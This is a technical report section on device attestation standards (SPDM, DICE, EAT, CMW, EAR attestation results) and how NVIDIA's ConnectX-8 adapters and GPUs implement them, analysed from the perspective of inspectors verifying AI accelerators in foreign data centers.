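### From version 1.2 to the international standard

By version 1.2, SPDM could deliver measurements and also set up secure sessions, in which the two sides encrypt and authenticate their messages. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) describes three ways for the two sides to authenticate each other: certificates, public keys installed beforehand, or a secret key that both already share.

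Sessions matter for attestation because a signature on measurements doesn't protect the data sent afterward. An attacker could let the requester check a genuine accelerator and then redirect its data to a different device. When the requester and device set up a session with certificates, each sends a fresh public value, and both use these values to compute the same secret keys. The device signs the exchanged messages with its certified key, so the requester knows that the device that can decrypt its data holds that key. The device can also include the summary hash of its measurements in the exchange.

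Version 1.3 brought several additions that bear on attestation:

- Devices can put a standard header on a manifest, so that a verifier can tell who defined its format.
- They can report running hashes and provide the log that goes with them.
- The requester can ask for the measurements of a pending update.
- A device can use one key for challenges and another for measurements.
- A device can notify the requester of certain events, including changes to its measurements.

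Notifications could save an inspector from requesting measurements every few minutes. But they go to the operator's server, within a secure session, and the operator could fail to pass them on. An inspector who relied on them would need another way to notice a missing one.

Version 1.4.0 mainly added post-quantum algorithms. DMTF also clarified many existing rules, such as how a device should respond to a request for an index it doesn't have.

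ISO/IEC 25706, published in February 2026, contains four DMTF specifications in 220 pages. One is SPDM, and another explains how to send SPDM messages over MCTP, a protocol for managing the components of a machine. The other two cover the encrypted messages of a secure session, with and without MCTP. DMTF wrote the text under its own editorial rules, and the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC adopted it through a procedure for existing industry specifications.

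The international text contains version 1.3.1, so it includes SM2 but none of the post-quantum algorithms. An agreement meant to last for decades might therefore need to cite version 1.4.0 or wait for a new edition of the international text. Both versions leave the meaning of the indices equally open, because the change log for 1.4.0 lists no new index assignments.

### Formal analyses

SPDM is so complicated that people can't reliably find its flaws by reading the specification. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023), in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, made the first formal models of the protocol, covering three modes of version 1.2.1. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof that a protocol model has a given security property or an attack that violates it. Tamarin assumes that the cryptography is perfect and that the attacker controls the network and can read, delete and insert messages.

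SPDM was too complex for a single model, so it was split into four. Proofs for the models that set up sessions show that the keys stay secret and that the two sides authenticate each other correctly. However, each proof covers only one way of setting up a session, while a real device may support several at once.

In 2024, Cremers and colleagues combined all the SPDM modes in one Tamarin model. It had 71 rules for how the protocol's state can change, while the earlier models had between 22 and 41 each. A comparable Tamarin model of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, has 63. The researchers found an attack, although they had expected to confirm that the modes were secure together.

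The attack affects sessions based on a shared secret key. An attacker on the network who doesn't know this key can switch between two modes partway through and then impersonate a legitimate party. Each mode was secure by itself, but they shared keys and other data, and version 1.2 didn't specify which steps could follow which. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation. DMTF registered it as a critical vulnerability, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

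They also proposed a correction and used Tamarin to prove that, within the limits of the model, the corrected version 1.2 resists this and all other attacks that combine its modes. DMTF adopted the correction in both the standard and libspdm. The changes listed for version 1.3 include a different starting value for deriving keys from a shared secret, which helps keep the modes separate. Many manufacturers probably use libspdm or follow it closely, so a device with an older copy could still have the flaw.

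The attack could have harmed a requester that accepted unsigned measurements because they arrived in a supposedly secure session, but it doesn't let anyone forge a signature on measurements. An inspecting body has a stronger reason than this attack to require signatures. A session protects messages only between the accelerator and the operator's server, so a remote inspector can't use the session to check what the server passes on.

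The 2024 proof applies to version 1.2 with the correction. It doesn't cover the event notifications of version 1.3 or the post-quantum key exchange of version 1.4. It concerns only the messages, so it can't rule out malicious firmware that follows the protocol and signs a false measurement with a key that the verifier accepts.

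## How evidence and verdicts are written down

An accelerator may report its firmware hash in a DICE certificate or an SPDM reply, and the host server may convert the hash to another format before a remote verifier sees it. Each conversion can drop or change information. This section traces those changes using a fictitious Acme accelerator whose layer 1 firmware has a SHA-256 digest beginning with 9a27 and a security version number (svn) of 7.

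### One fact in four formats

In a DICE certificate, the fact goes into the DiceTcbInfo extension. Without the binary encoding, it looks like this:

```
vendor    Acme
model     Accelerator X
layer     1
svn       7
fwids     SHA-256, 9a27…
signer    layer 0
```

SPDM needs two measurement blocks, one for the digest and one for the version number:

```
02 01 23 00 01 20 00 9a 27 …
03 01 0b 00 87 08 00 07 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
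signer    the layer that answers SPDM requests
```

These bytes don't identify the maker, model or layer, and the verifier has to look up the hash algorithm in the earlier negotiation. But the signature covers the requester's fresh nonce, which the certificate doesn't contain.

The two versions also differ in who makes the claim. Layer 0 measured layer 1 for the certificate, but if layer 1 answers the SPDM requests, it fills in the measurement blocks itself. Malicious firmware there could write the permitted digest in block 2, although the certificate would still contain the digest that layer 0 measured. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024), which explains how to combine the two standards, therefore expects a verifier to check the certificate's measurement of a layer before relying on what that layer reports. It also advises against reporting the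 same measurement in both places. Acme would then put layer 1's digest only in the certificate and use the blocks for parts that layer 1 measures, such as the memory controller's firmware.

The same document defines concise evidence, which a device can place in SPDM's manifest at index 253. Concise evidence has the same structure as the reference values in a CoRIM file, so a verifier can compare the two field by field:

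```
block 253
  about     vendor Acme, model Accelerator X, layer 1
  values    svn 7
            digest SHA-256, 9a27…
  look up   reference values on Acme's server
signer    the layer that answers SPDM requests
```

The manifest again includes the maker, model and layer, and it can also include where the verifier can find reference values. Software can recognize this kind of manifest by its first three bytes, d9 02 3a, which encode the registered number 570.

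The fourth format is EAT, the IETF's token for attestation claims. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* gives rules for using it in data centers, where this industry group shares hardware designs. The rules put concise evidence inside the token:

```
profile   1.3.6.1.4.1.42623.1.3
nonce     the verifier's random number
debug     disabled
evidence  vendor Acme, model Accelerator X, layer 1
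          svn 7; digest SHA-256, 9a27…
signer    the device's attestation key
```

The token contains its own nonce and signature, so a verifier can check it without the earlier SPDM messages. It also includes the debug status, which the other three sketches omit.

| | DICE certificate | SPDM blocks | Concise evidence in SPDM | EAT with the Open Compute Project's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, model and layer | Optional fields | Absent | Optional fields | Optional fields |
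| Hash algorithm | Next to the digest | In the negotiation | Next to the digest | Next to the digest |
| Verifier's nonce | Absent | In the signed messages | In the signed messages | In the token |
| Debug status | Optional flag | Optional separate block | Optional | Required |

### When the server translates for the device

Acme's manifest can refer to blocks 2 and 3 to avoid writing the digest twice. The Trusted Computing Group calls these indirect measurements. A lead attester, such as software on the server's main processor, then copies the values from the blocks into concise evidence before sending it to the verifier.

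The Trusted Computing Group's table for converting SPDM measurements into concise evidence drops SPDM's codes for what was hashed, such as firmware or a configuration, so the verifier must rely on the description of the component to know what the digest covers. The lead attester also has to reverse the byte order of the version number, because SPDM sends the lowest byte first and concise evidence puts the highest first. If two digests would end up in the same field, the lead attester should discard the reference to them.

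Translation may also change whose signature protects the evidence, because the accelerator signed the original SPDM messages, not the new text. The lead attester can attach those signed messages or sign the translated evidence with its own key. The Trusted Computing Group notes that in the second case, the lead attester's authentication may replace the accelerator's. This matters little to a company that trusts its own server. But an inspector in a foreign data center would have to rely on the operator's server for the claim that an accelerator reported 9a27, so an agreement would need to require the original messages.

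A verifier may have to translate the evidence again, into the internal form that CoRIM uses for comparisons. *Evidence Transformations* (D'Amato, Draper and Smith, 2025), an IETF working-group draft, gives rules for this step. All twelve DiceTcbInfo fields have a place in the internal form, so little should be lost from a certificate, but the rules for SPDM contain mistakes.

The draft's conversion rule lists the hexadecimal codes 80 to 83 for digests, although the draft assigns these codes to raw values. Acme's digest has code 01, so a verifier that followed the rule literally would skip it. The verifier would also skip the security version number, which has code 87, because the rule lists that number under code 07.

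The rule for DICE flags is more dangerous. Under the draft, if a certificate's debug flag is 1, meaning debugging is on, the verifier records debugging as off. The rule reverses the recovery flag too, probably because most of the other flags are negative, such as "not secure", and do need to be reversed. A policy that required debugging to be off would accept a chip in debug mode and reject one that wasn't.

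This version of the draft expired in April 2026. A careful programmer would probably notice the mistakes, but if one state's programmers corrected them and another's followed the draft as written, the two states' verifiers would interpret the same certificate in opposite ways.

### Why EAT leaves so much open

The IETF published EAT as RFC 9711. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, describe it as a framework for defining tokens, because no single set of claims could suit everything from a water meter to a smartphone. Their simplest example contains five claims:

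- a nonce,
- a permanent identifier for the individual device, similar to a serial number,
- a number that identifies the manufacturer,
- the software's name, "Acme IoT OS", and
- the software's version, "3.1.4".

This set of claims is valid even though it contains no hash. The device reports its software's name, but the verifier has nothing to compare with the software itself.

A token can use either CBOR or JSON, a text format. JSON tokens identify claims by name and CBOR tokens by number, so the nonce is "eat_nonce" in JSON and 10 in CBOR. The device typically signs the claims with its attestation key, using existing standards for signed JSON or CBOR. EAT doesn't restrict the signature algorithm. It also sets no minimum for the device's security, so a token may come from a chip built to resist laboratory attacks or from ordinary software.

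No claim is mandatory in general, and software must ignore claims it doesn't recognize unless the application requires them. This lets manufacturers add claims without breaking older verifiers, but it could also lead a verifier to approve a chip that an agreement forbids. For example, one state's accelerators might report in a new claim that the fast links between chips are on. If the other state's verifier doesn't recognize that claim, it would ignore it and could approve the chip even though the agreement forbids it.

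Two parties that exchange a token need a profile, a document that fixes the required claims, encoding, algorithms and other options. The token can include the profile's identifier so that the verifier can apply the right rules.

A profile must also specify a format for measurements. The Open Compute Project chose concise evidence, but the IETF's April 2026 list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, includes a different format for measured firmware and software in an EAT. A verifier that supports only one of these formats could check the signature on a token that uses the other and still be unable to read the firmware hash.

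### Two profiles for the same accelerator

The Open Compute Project's profile requires four claims: the nonce, the debug status, the profile identifier and the measurements. Devices must be able to sign with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, the only algorithm the profile specifies. The group plans a separate profile, with a new identifier, for the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA. Two states could likewise write a version for China's SM2 that keeps the claims and changes only the cryptography.

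Even this profile only recommends that the evidence describe each component comprehensively, including its firmware digest and security version number. It doesn't require any evidence about the software that collects the measurements. An optional DICE extension in the attestation key's certificate can describe that software. An inspecting body would have to require the comprehensive component descriptions, the evidence about the collecting software and the DICE extension.

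The profile's text and its formal schema also disagree on whether the token's issuer and unique identifier are optional. The text lists them as optional, but the schema omits the question mark that would make them so. Software generated from the schema would reject tokens that the text allows.

Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, take a different approach. Their draft concerns confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the server. Before such a machine uses an accelerator, it needs evidence about the accelerator, and a remote verifier may want to see that evidence too. Software in the virtual machine collects SPDM data from each device and packs it into one token:

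```
profile   tag:linaro.org,2025:device#1.0.0
nonce     the verifier's random number
device    spdm:ACME:ACCELERATOR-X:5000
  2       changeable firmware, digest SHA-256, 9a27…
  3       security version number, 07 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
  proof   the SPDM messages, both nonces and the signature (optional)
  slot 0  the device's certificate chain
signer    software in the virtual machine
```

This version keeps SPDM's measurement numbering and type codes. The verifier still has to know what Acme reports at index 2, because Poirier and colleagues leave it to a future CoRIM profile to link measurements to reference values.

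| | Open Compute Project | Poirier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the token | The device | Software in the virtual machine |
| Form of the measurements | Concise evidence | SPDM blocks 1 to 239 |
| Signature algorithm | ECDSA on P-384 | Any, with common ones recommended |
| Debug status | Required | Only if the device reports it |
| Device's own signature | On the token | On the SPDM messages, if included |
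| Status | Version 1.0 | Individual draft, version 10 |

The optional proof matters most for an inspection because it lets a remote verifier check the accelerator's own signature on the measurements, rather than depend on the software that packed the token. Neither device in the draft's worked example includes a signature on its measurements.

The token's list of measurements stops at index 239, so it can't hold the manifest at 253 or the device mode at 254. These can appear only in the SPDM messages copied into the proof, and only if the virtual machine requested them.

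An EAT nonce can be 8 to 64 bytes long, and the one in the draft's example is 64, while an SPDM nonce is always 32. If an agreement fixed the EAT nonce at 32 bytes, the software could pass the inspector's nonce to the accelerator unchanged, and the verifier could check that the EAT and SPDM nonces matched.

The token can also list older devices that don't support SPDM. Such a device needs to supply only its vendor and product codes, which don't prove where it came from. An inspector counting the entries in a token would have to count these devices separately.

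### CMW, a labelled envelope

A server may send the verifier an EAT from its main processor and concise evidence from an accelerator, and the verifier must first tell the two apart. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)*, by Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, defines a common wrapper for this purpose. The IETF published the document as RFC 9999 in July 2026.

The basic form, called a record, contains a label for the format, the message itself and an optional number for the kind of message. The number is 1 for reference values, 2 for endorsements, 4 for evidence, 8 for attestation results and 16 for an appraisal policy. A CoRIM file with both reference values and endorsements gets 1 + 2 = 3. The number is useful when the label alone is ambiguous, as with an EAT, which can contain either evidence or a verdict.

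One of the RFC's examples is only nine bytes long:

82 19 fd e7 44 23 47 da 55

The first byte indicates that two items follow. The next three bytes encode the format's registered number, 64999, and the byte 44 indicates that four bytes of content follow. The receiving software looks up 64999 and passes those four bytes to the matching parser, without needing to interpret them itself.

A second form, the tag, merges the label into a single CBOR number. The third, the collection, bundles several wrapped messages under names of the sender's choice:

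```
processor     application/eat+cwt   (token)      4
accelerator   application/ce+cbor   (evidence)   4
```

A collection can contain other collections, so a rack could bundle the evidence from its servers. The Trusted Computing Group has its own version of the wrapper for DICE certificates, but that version can't hold collections.

The wrapper provides no security. If the evidence in a collection is about one server, the messages must be tied together. Otherwise an attacker could replace the evidence from a compromised accelerator with evidence from a healthy one elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues allow several ways to do this, including signing the whole collection or putting the same nonce in every message. For an inspector, the nonce is the weaker choice because it shows only that the chips answered the same request, and they could be in different buildings. A signature over the collection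 is only as reliable as whoever holds the key, and in a foreign data center that may be the operator.

CMW also doesn't standardize the meaning of the messages it wraps. Suppose an agreement requires debugging to be off. The processor's EAT may have a debug claim, while the accelerator's concise evidence may contain the raw device-mode value from SPDM. The verifier can use the wrapper to choose the right parser for each message, but it still needs a separate rule for each format. If a device doesn't report its debug status, the wrapper can't supply it.

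The Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) assigns a number to appraisal policies, so two states could exchange wrapped policies today. But the RATS working group's charter excludes policy formats, so the states would have to define the format themselves.

### Verdicts in four tiers

A relying party usually wants a short answer instead of a list of hashes. Two IETF drafts define one. AR4SI (Attestation Results for Secure Interactions) supplies the vocabulary, and EAR (EAT Attestation Results) puts it into an EAT. Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, use four tiers from AR4SI:

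- "Affirming" means that the verifier found the device's state acceptable.
- "Warning" covers problems such as known vulnerabilities.
- "Contraindicated" means that it found a serious problem, such as unauthorized code in memory.
- "None" means that it makes no claim.

The verifier gives a rating in up to eight categories, including the device's identity, its hardware, its configuration and its executable code. Together these ratings form the trustworthiness vector. The overall status can't be better than the worst rating, so a genuine accelerator with unauthorized firmware is contraindicated. For the Acme accelerator, a favorable verdict might look like this:

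```
issued       December 5, 2026, 12:00
verifier     Example Verifier, build 1.4
accelerator  affirming
  identity     affirming
  hardware     affirming
  executables  affirming
  policy       example-policy-17
```

The relying party learns who judged the accelerator, when, and under which policy. It doesn't see the digest 9a27, the version number 7 or the list of digests that the verifier accepts. The policy appears only as an identifier, so two verifiers with different lists could issue identical verdicts, and the relying party can't see what a policy contains unless somebody publishes it.

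A relying party that reads only the overall status can also miss that nobody checked the software. In one of the draft's examples, the verifier rates a protected program "affirming" overall although it rated only the program's identity. The program's code has no rating ("none"), perhaps because the verifier had no reference values for it, and this doesn't lower the overall status here. The party requesting the verdict can ask the verifier to leave out the individual ratings, although Fossati and colleagues advise against it.

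In another example, the draft's explanation rates a device's configuration as "warning", but the printed verdict has no entry for configuration. Software reading the verdict would interpret the missing entry as "none".

The draft gives the verifier several optional ways to reveal more. The verifier can attach the complete original evidence in a CMW record, so that an auditor or a second verifier can judge it again. It can also list claims from the device separately from those it added itself, such as a laboratory's certificate number. This separation matters because a verdict in EAT form may contain claims that the verifier merely copied. Lundblade and colleagues leave the verifier's rules to local policy, and a relying party has to know those rules to interpret such claims.

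A verdict can also contain two nonces. One comes from whoever asked for the verdict and shows that the verdict is recent. The other comes from the evidence and lets a relying party that sent the challenge check that the device answered it. An inspecting body that received verdicts from another state's verifier would want both nonces and the original evidence. But the evidence would expose the operator's firmware versions, which is one reason to send only a verdict.

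Some verdicts may not show how strong the evidence was. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes a standard way to express the location or jurisdiction of a computation in an EAT verdict. The format would be the same whichever method produced the location evidence, so a state that received such a verdict would have to find out which method was used before it could judge how much to trust the verdict.

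Neither verdict format is finished. Version 4 of EAR, a draft by Fossati and colleagues, is dated May 26, 2026, and was due to expire on November 27. Its status page shows that the working group marked it as "Waiting for Referenced Document". AR4SI, which defines the tiers EAR uses, was due for the working group's last call in April 2026 but was missing from the IETF's list of current drafts that month. An agreement signed now would have to copy the tier definitions into its own text or name a particular version.

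### Open-source software for these formats

Programmers can already try much of this with Veraison, the open-source project that also provides the main CoRIM implementation and has software for both ends of the exchange. Its ratsd program runs on the machine under inspection, where it passes the verifier's nonce to each device, gathers the evidence and signs it as a CMW collection, as Poirier and colleagues describe. Veraison's verifier uses its own extension to EAR to add a public key to the verdict after checking that key. A relying party could then use the key to recognize the same device later.

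The IETF's page for a 2025 version of EAR, by Fossati and colleagues, links to open-source libraries in C, Go and Rust. The OpenPRoT project bases its firmware attestation specification on the RATS architecture, EAT and CoRIM. It leaves others to provide the remote verifier, the services that distribute reference values, and the policies for particular uses.

A successful exchange between two Veraison programs would show that the formats can work, but not that the documents are clear, because programmers on the same project can settle ambiguities among themselves. Rival states would learn more by having two teams each write a verifier from the documents alone, then testing both verifiers on the same evidence. One certificate from a chip in debug mode would show whether either team had copied the reversed flag.

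## How NVIDIA devices put the standards into practice

NVIDIA, an American company, sells the GPUs that do the computing in many AI data centers and the network adapters that connect the servers. It documents attestation for both, but uses different file formats for them. The documentation for the ConnectX-8 adapter is detailed enough to follow a check from the first request to the verdict.

### Requesting measurements from a ConnectX-8

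The ConnectX-8 uses SPDM 1.1, according to NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025), and NVIDIA still listed that version in March 2026. The adapter supports eight commands. Seven are for negotiating the connection, fetching certificates and measurements, and issuing a challenge. The eighth, RESPOND_IF_READY, lets the requester retrieve a response that the adapter needed more time to prepare.

The adapter can sign its measurements, but its listed capabilities don't include taking new measurements for every request, so an inspector who wanted them might have to require a restart first. The only algorithms listed are SHA-384 for hashes and ECDSA on the P-384 curve for signatures. A Chinese verifier therefore couldn't use SM2 and SM3 with this adapter, even though the current SPDM standard allows them.

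A server's management controller, a small separate computer for administering the server remotely, can relay the request. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes this for the BlueField, a related adapter with its own general-purpose processors. The client sends the controller a web request with a 32-byte nonce, a certificate slot number and a list of measurement indices. If the list is missing, the controller requests all measurements. The controller returns a task number, and the client downloads the signed measurements when the task finishes.

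NVIDIA tells clients to generate a new nonce for every request, but the first sample command in its document contains no nonce. The BlueField's interface accepts only slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's certificate chain. Customers can install their own chains in the ConnectX-8's other slots, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*, but a client couldn't select them through an interface like the BlueField's.

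The certificate chain in slot 0 has six levels, L1 to L6. The first three come with the device image, and NVIDIA adds L4 during manufacturing. The adapter generates L5 and L6 each time it starts, as DICE prescribes. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. The adapter signs its measurements with the L6 key.

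The ConnectX-8 is one of the devices that use DiceTcbInfo's identifier, 2.23.133.5.4.1, for other data, here the two hashes. NVIDIA explains that the adapter follows an older draft. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the next model, the ConnectX-9, uses a different identifier, 2.23.133.5.4.1.1. A verifier therefore needs a separate rule for each generation.

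### What each index contains

SPDM lets vendors decide what to report at each index. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* publishes the list for this adapter. Version 1.3.0 of the list has these entries:

| Index | Content | Form | Reference value published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of this list | Raw, 4 bytes | Yes |
| 2 | Firmware of the platform security controller | SHA-512 | Yes |
| 3–4 | Equipment maker's firmware settings | SHA-512 | Yes |
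| 5–6 | NVIDIA's firmware settings | SHA-512 | Yes |
| 7–8 | Firmware versions | Raw, 9 and 3 bytes | Yes |
| 9–10 | Security version numbers | Raw, 3 bytes and 1 byte | Yes |
| 11 | Network firmware | SHA-512 | Yes |
| 12 | Hardware configuration | SHA-512 | Yes |
| 13 | "Instance-based" hardware configuration | SHA-512 | No |
| 14 | Use of debug tokens | Raw, 4 bytes | Yes, all zeros |
| 15–16 | The two hashes from certificates L5 and L6 | SHA-384, labelled as raw data | Yes |
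| 17 | Device identifier | Raw, 9 bytes | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security version numbers | Raw, 3 bytes | No |
| 19–49 | Reserved | Raw, 1 byte each | No |
| 50 | Debug token configuration | Raw, 92 bytes | No |
| 51 | Device identifiers in another format | Raw, length varies | Yes |

A verifier has to read index 1 first because it holds the version of the list, and the meaning of an index can change between versions. Index 18, for example, held device identifiers in version 1.1.0, was reserved in 1.2.0 and holds minimum security version numbers in 1.3.0. The first byte of index 1 is the patch number, the next two are the minor version and the last is the major version, so version 1.3.0 is encoded as 00 03 00 01.

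Index 11 holds the hash of the network firmware. Its block has the usual SPDM layout, with larger sizes because a SHA-512 digest is longer than a SHA-256 one:

0b 01 43 00 01 40 00 …

Here 0b is hexadecimal for index 11, and 40 00 gives the length of the digest, 64 bytes. The verifier compares the digest with NVIDIA's published value.

Index 14 shows whether anyone has used a debug token, a file that unlocks debugging or support functions. The adapter has three kinds of token and uses two bits for each. The first bit shows whether somebody has applied the token since the last reset, and the second shows whether it is in use now. The second pair of bits covers debug firmware. A value of 0c 00 00 00 therefore means a debug firmware token is in use, while 04 00 00 00 means somebody has applied one since the last reset but it is no longer in use.

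NVIDIA's reference value is zero, so a verifier that requires a match rejects both cases. But an operator could use a token, reset the adapter and then report zero. DMTF's device mode block, at index 254, could reveal earlier invasive debugging, but the ConnectX-8's list ends at index 51 and so doesn't include it.

A note in the newest, undated edition says the adapter no longer reports the reserved indices 19 to 49 "in SPDM 1.2 and later versions". Some newer ConnectX-8 firmware may therefore support SPDM 1.2.

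### Which reference values NVIDIA publishes

NVIDIA publishes reference values for 17 of the 20 indices that carry information. It can't publish a common value for index 50, which includes a nonce and the individual adapter's identifier. The same is probably true of index 13, since its description as "instance-based" suggests that the value differs between adapters. An inspecting body could record the index 13 value when it first registers an adapter and ask for an explanation if the value later changes.

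Index 18 gives three minimum security version numbers, which presumably set the oldest firmware the adapter will accept. If a minimum is too low, an operator may be able to install an old version with a known flaw. An inspecting body would have to choose its own acceptable minimum.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in CoRIM files, which customers can download from its reference value service or with the firmware, so an inspecting body can collect them in advance. The files follow version 6 of the CoRIM draft, according to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, while the IETF had reached version 12 by November 2026. As of July 2025, users of Veraison's command-line tool had to install a compatibility version to read the files, according to NVIDIA's *Tools and Utilities*.

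IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a page on the RATS group's wiki, decodes one of these files, for the older ConnectX-7, as it stood in April 2025. The file contained reference values for five indices, but it named no profile and described the device only by its vendor's name, "NVIDIA". A verifier holding files for several NVIDIA products would have to rely on the file names to tell which product each reference value belonged to. The file also gave only a web address for the signer's certificate, so a verifier that works offline would need a copy of the certificate downloaded beforehand.

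NVIDIA leaves customers to decide whether an adapter passes, using a verifier they write or choose. The verifier would check the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce, read index 1 and compare the 17 entries with the CoRIM file. It should also compare indices 15 and 16 with the hashes in certificates L5 and L6, which are harder for malicious firmware to falsify. Finally, it would apply the customer's policy.

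### Where the adapter falls short of industry requirements

NVIDIA describes its adapters' attestation as based on SPDM and the Open Compute Project's guidelines. Those guidelines, *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023), require SPDM 1.2 or higher. OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project, sets the same minimum and requires its devices to follow the guidelines, according to its *SPDM* document.

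| | ConnectX-8 | Open Compute Project | OpenPRoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM version | 1.1 | 1.2 or higher | 1.2 or higher |
| New measurements for every request | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Commands for installing an owner's certificate | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-384 | Several recommended | At least SHA3-384 |
| Signature algorithm | ECDSA on P-384 | Several recommended | At least ECDSA on P-384 |
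| Form of the evidence | NVIDIA's own list of indices | EAT or concise evidence | EAT or concise evidence |

SHA-384 and SHA3-384 are different functions. An OpenPRoT requester that supported only the required minimum would share neither an SPDM version nor a hash algorithm with the adapter. OpenPRoT lets builders add SHA-384 and change the supported SPDM versions, so they could fix both mismatches in software.

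The format of the evidence is a bigger obstacle. The ConnectX-8 already signs with the one algorithm that the Open Compute Project requires for its tokens, but it doesn't produce the tokens, so a verifier built on OpenPRoT would need a plug-in for it. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* requires such a plug-in to read the evidence, extract the claims, check the signature, find the reference values and apply the policy, which is most of a verifier's work.

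The Open Compute Project requires a device without a manifest to put its token at index 240. DMTF reserves that index but has not assigned it, so a later version of SPDM could give it another meaning.

### Attesting a GPU

NVIDIA's documentation covers GPUs of the Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell. The check of a Blackwell GPU begins on the machine that contains it, where a command-line tool called nvattest obtains a signed report through NVIDIA's management library or reads a saved one. The evidence given to the verifier consists of an SPDM request and the GPU's response, encoded as text, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*.

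The reference values come from two files, one for the version of the driver, the software through which the server uses the GPU, and one for the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. Both files list SHA-384 hashes by index and mark each as active or inactive. The verifier checks that the files don't both have an active hash at the same index, then compares the active hashes with the report.

These files use SWID, an older XML format, for all Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. A verifier for a server with a Blackwell GPU and a ConnectX-8 therefore has to read two formats from the same manufacturer. The GPU files are more convenient in that they contain the signer's certificates.

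The "driver" measurements may also cover less than their name suggests. In a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified kernel module (a part of the driver that runs inside the server's operating system) and found that the comparison with the reference values still passed. This is only one user's report, and the user asked whether they had missed a step. If the report is right, a successful result doesn't show that the driver on the server is unaltered, and an inspector would need separate evidence from the server's processor.

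### What NVIDIA's verification service returns

NVIDIA runs a verifier in the cloud, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. It has supported Blackwell since January 2025. The customer sends the evidence, and the service returns signed tokens in EAT format, one for the whole request and one for each GPU. The overall token contains a hash of each GPU's claims, so nobody can exchange a GPU's token for another without detection. Shortened, a favorable verdict on one GPU might look like this:

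```
overall token
  x-nvidia-overall-att-result            true
  eat_nonce                              the requester's nonce
  submods                                hash of the claims for GPU-0
token for GPU-0
  measres                                success
  secboot                                true
  dbgstat                                disabled
  x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version            590.16
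  x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match  true
```

The claim "measres" means that the measurements match the reference values, "secboot" means that secure boot is on, and "dbgstat" means that debugging is off. Another claim means that the driver's reference file is for the driver version that the GPU reported.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 possible claims about each GPU in version 3.0, the newest. Of these, 23 have names beginning with "x-nvidia", so general EAT software can read the token, but interpreting most of it requires NVIDIA's documentation. That documentation isn't always current. For example, it says one claim confirms that the GPU is from the Ampere or Hopper generation, although the service also accepts Blackwell.

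Version 3.0 separately reports many checks that version 2.0 combined. A relying party can now see, for instance, whether a certificate has expired or NVIDIA has revoked it. The verdict gives the driver and VBIOS versions but not their hashes, so anyone who wants to repeat the comparison needs the original evidence. An optional claim identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs together. This might help an inspector work out which GPUs share a switch.

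The verdict also depends on rules that NVIDIA can change. NVIDIA marks the reference files of pre-release drivers by putting their certificates on hold. Until December 2024, GPUs with such drivers could pass. The service then began to fail them unless the customer chose to allow certificates on hold.

According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, the company collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to run, secure or debug the service. An inspecting body that sent its evidence to the service would therefore show NVIDIA which GPUs it was checking.

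### What an inspector can check without NVIDIA

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, a local verifier does the comparison on the customer's own machine, but in its usual form it still contacts two NVIDIA services. One supplies the reference files, and the other reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The check can therefore fail just because the machine has no internet access.

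A verifier can do much of the checking offline. With NVIDIA's root certificate and saved copies of the two reference files, it can check the report's signature, certificate chain and nonce and compare the hashes. The nvattest tool accepts saved evidence and a customer's own policy, and users can replace the addresses of both NVIDIA services, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the tool. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* also lists an option for the programming library behind the tool to read reference files from disk.

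Checking a certificate's current status is the hard part of an offline inspection. NVIDIA's status replies contain a nonce from the verifier, so a stored reply can't be reused for a later request. The inspector therefore has to accept a somewhat older status and set a limit on its age.

NVIDIA's Trust Outpost, a product for sites without internet access, stores reference files and certificate statuses on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Without a commercial license, customers may use NVIDIA's ordinary services only to develop a confidential computing service, according to its *API Documentation*. An inspecting body would need to establish its right to use the software and data before depending on them.

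### Which of NVIDIA's roles an outsider can take over

NVIDIA makes the devices, vouches for their keys and supplies the reference values. For GPUs, it also offers to judge the evidence. Outsiders can take over some of these roles much more easily than others.

| Role | Held by | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | NVIDIA | Nothing, for an existing device |
| Endorser | NVIDIA | Add a certificate chain to a ConnectX-8 |
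| Reference value provider | NVIDIA | Store copies, or accept only some of the values |
| Verifier for adapters | The customer | Write or choose the software |
| Verifier for GPUs | NVIDIA's service or a local verifier | Run a local verifier or write a new one |
| Relying party owner | The customer | Write the policy |

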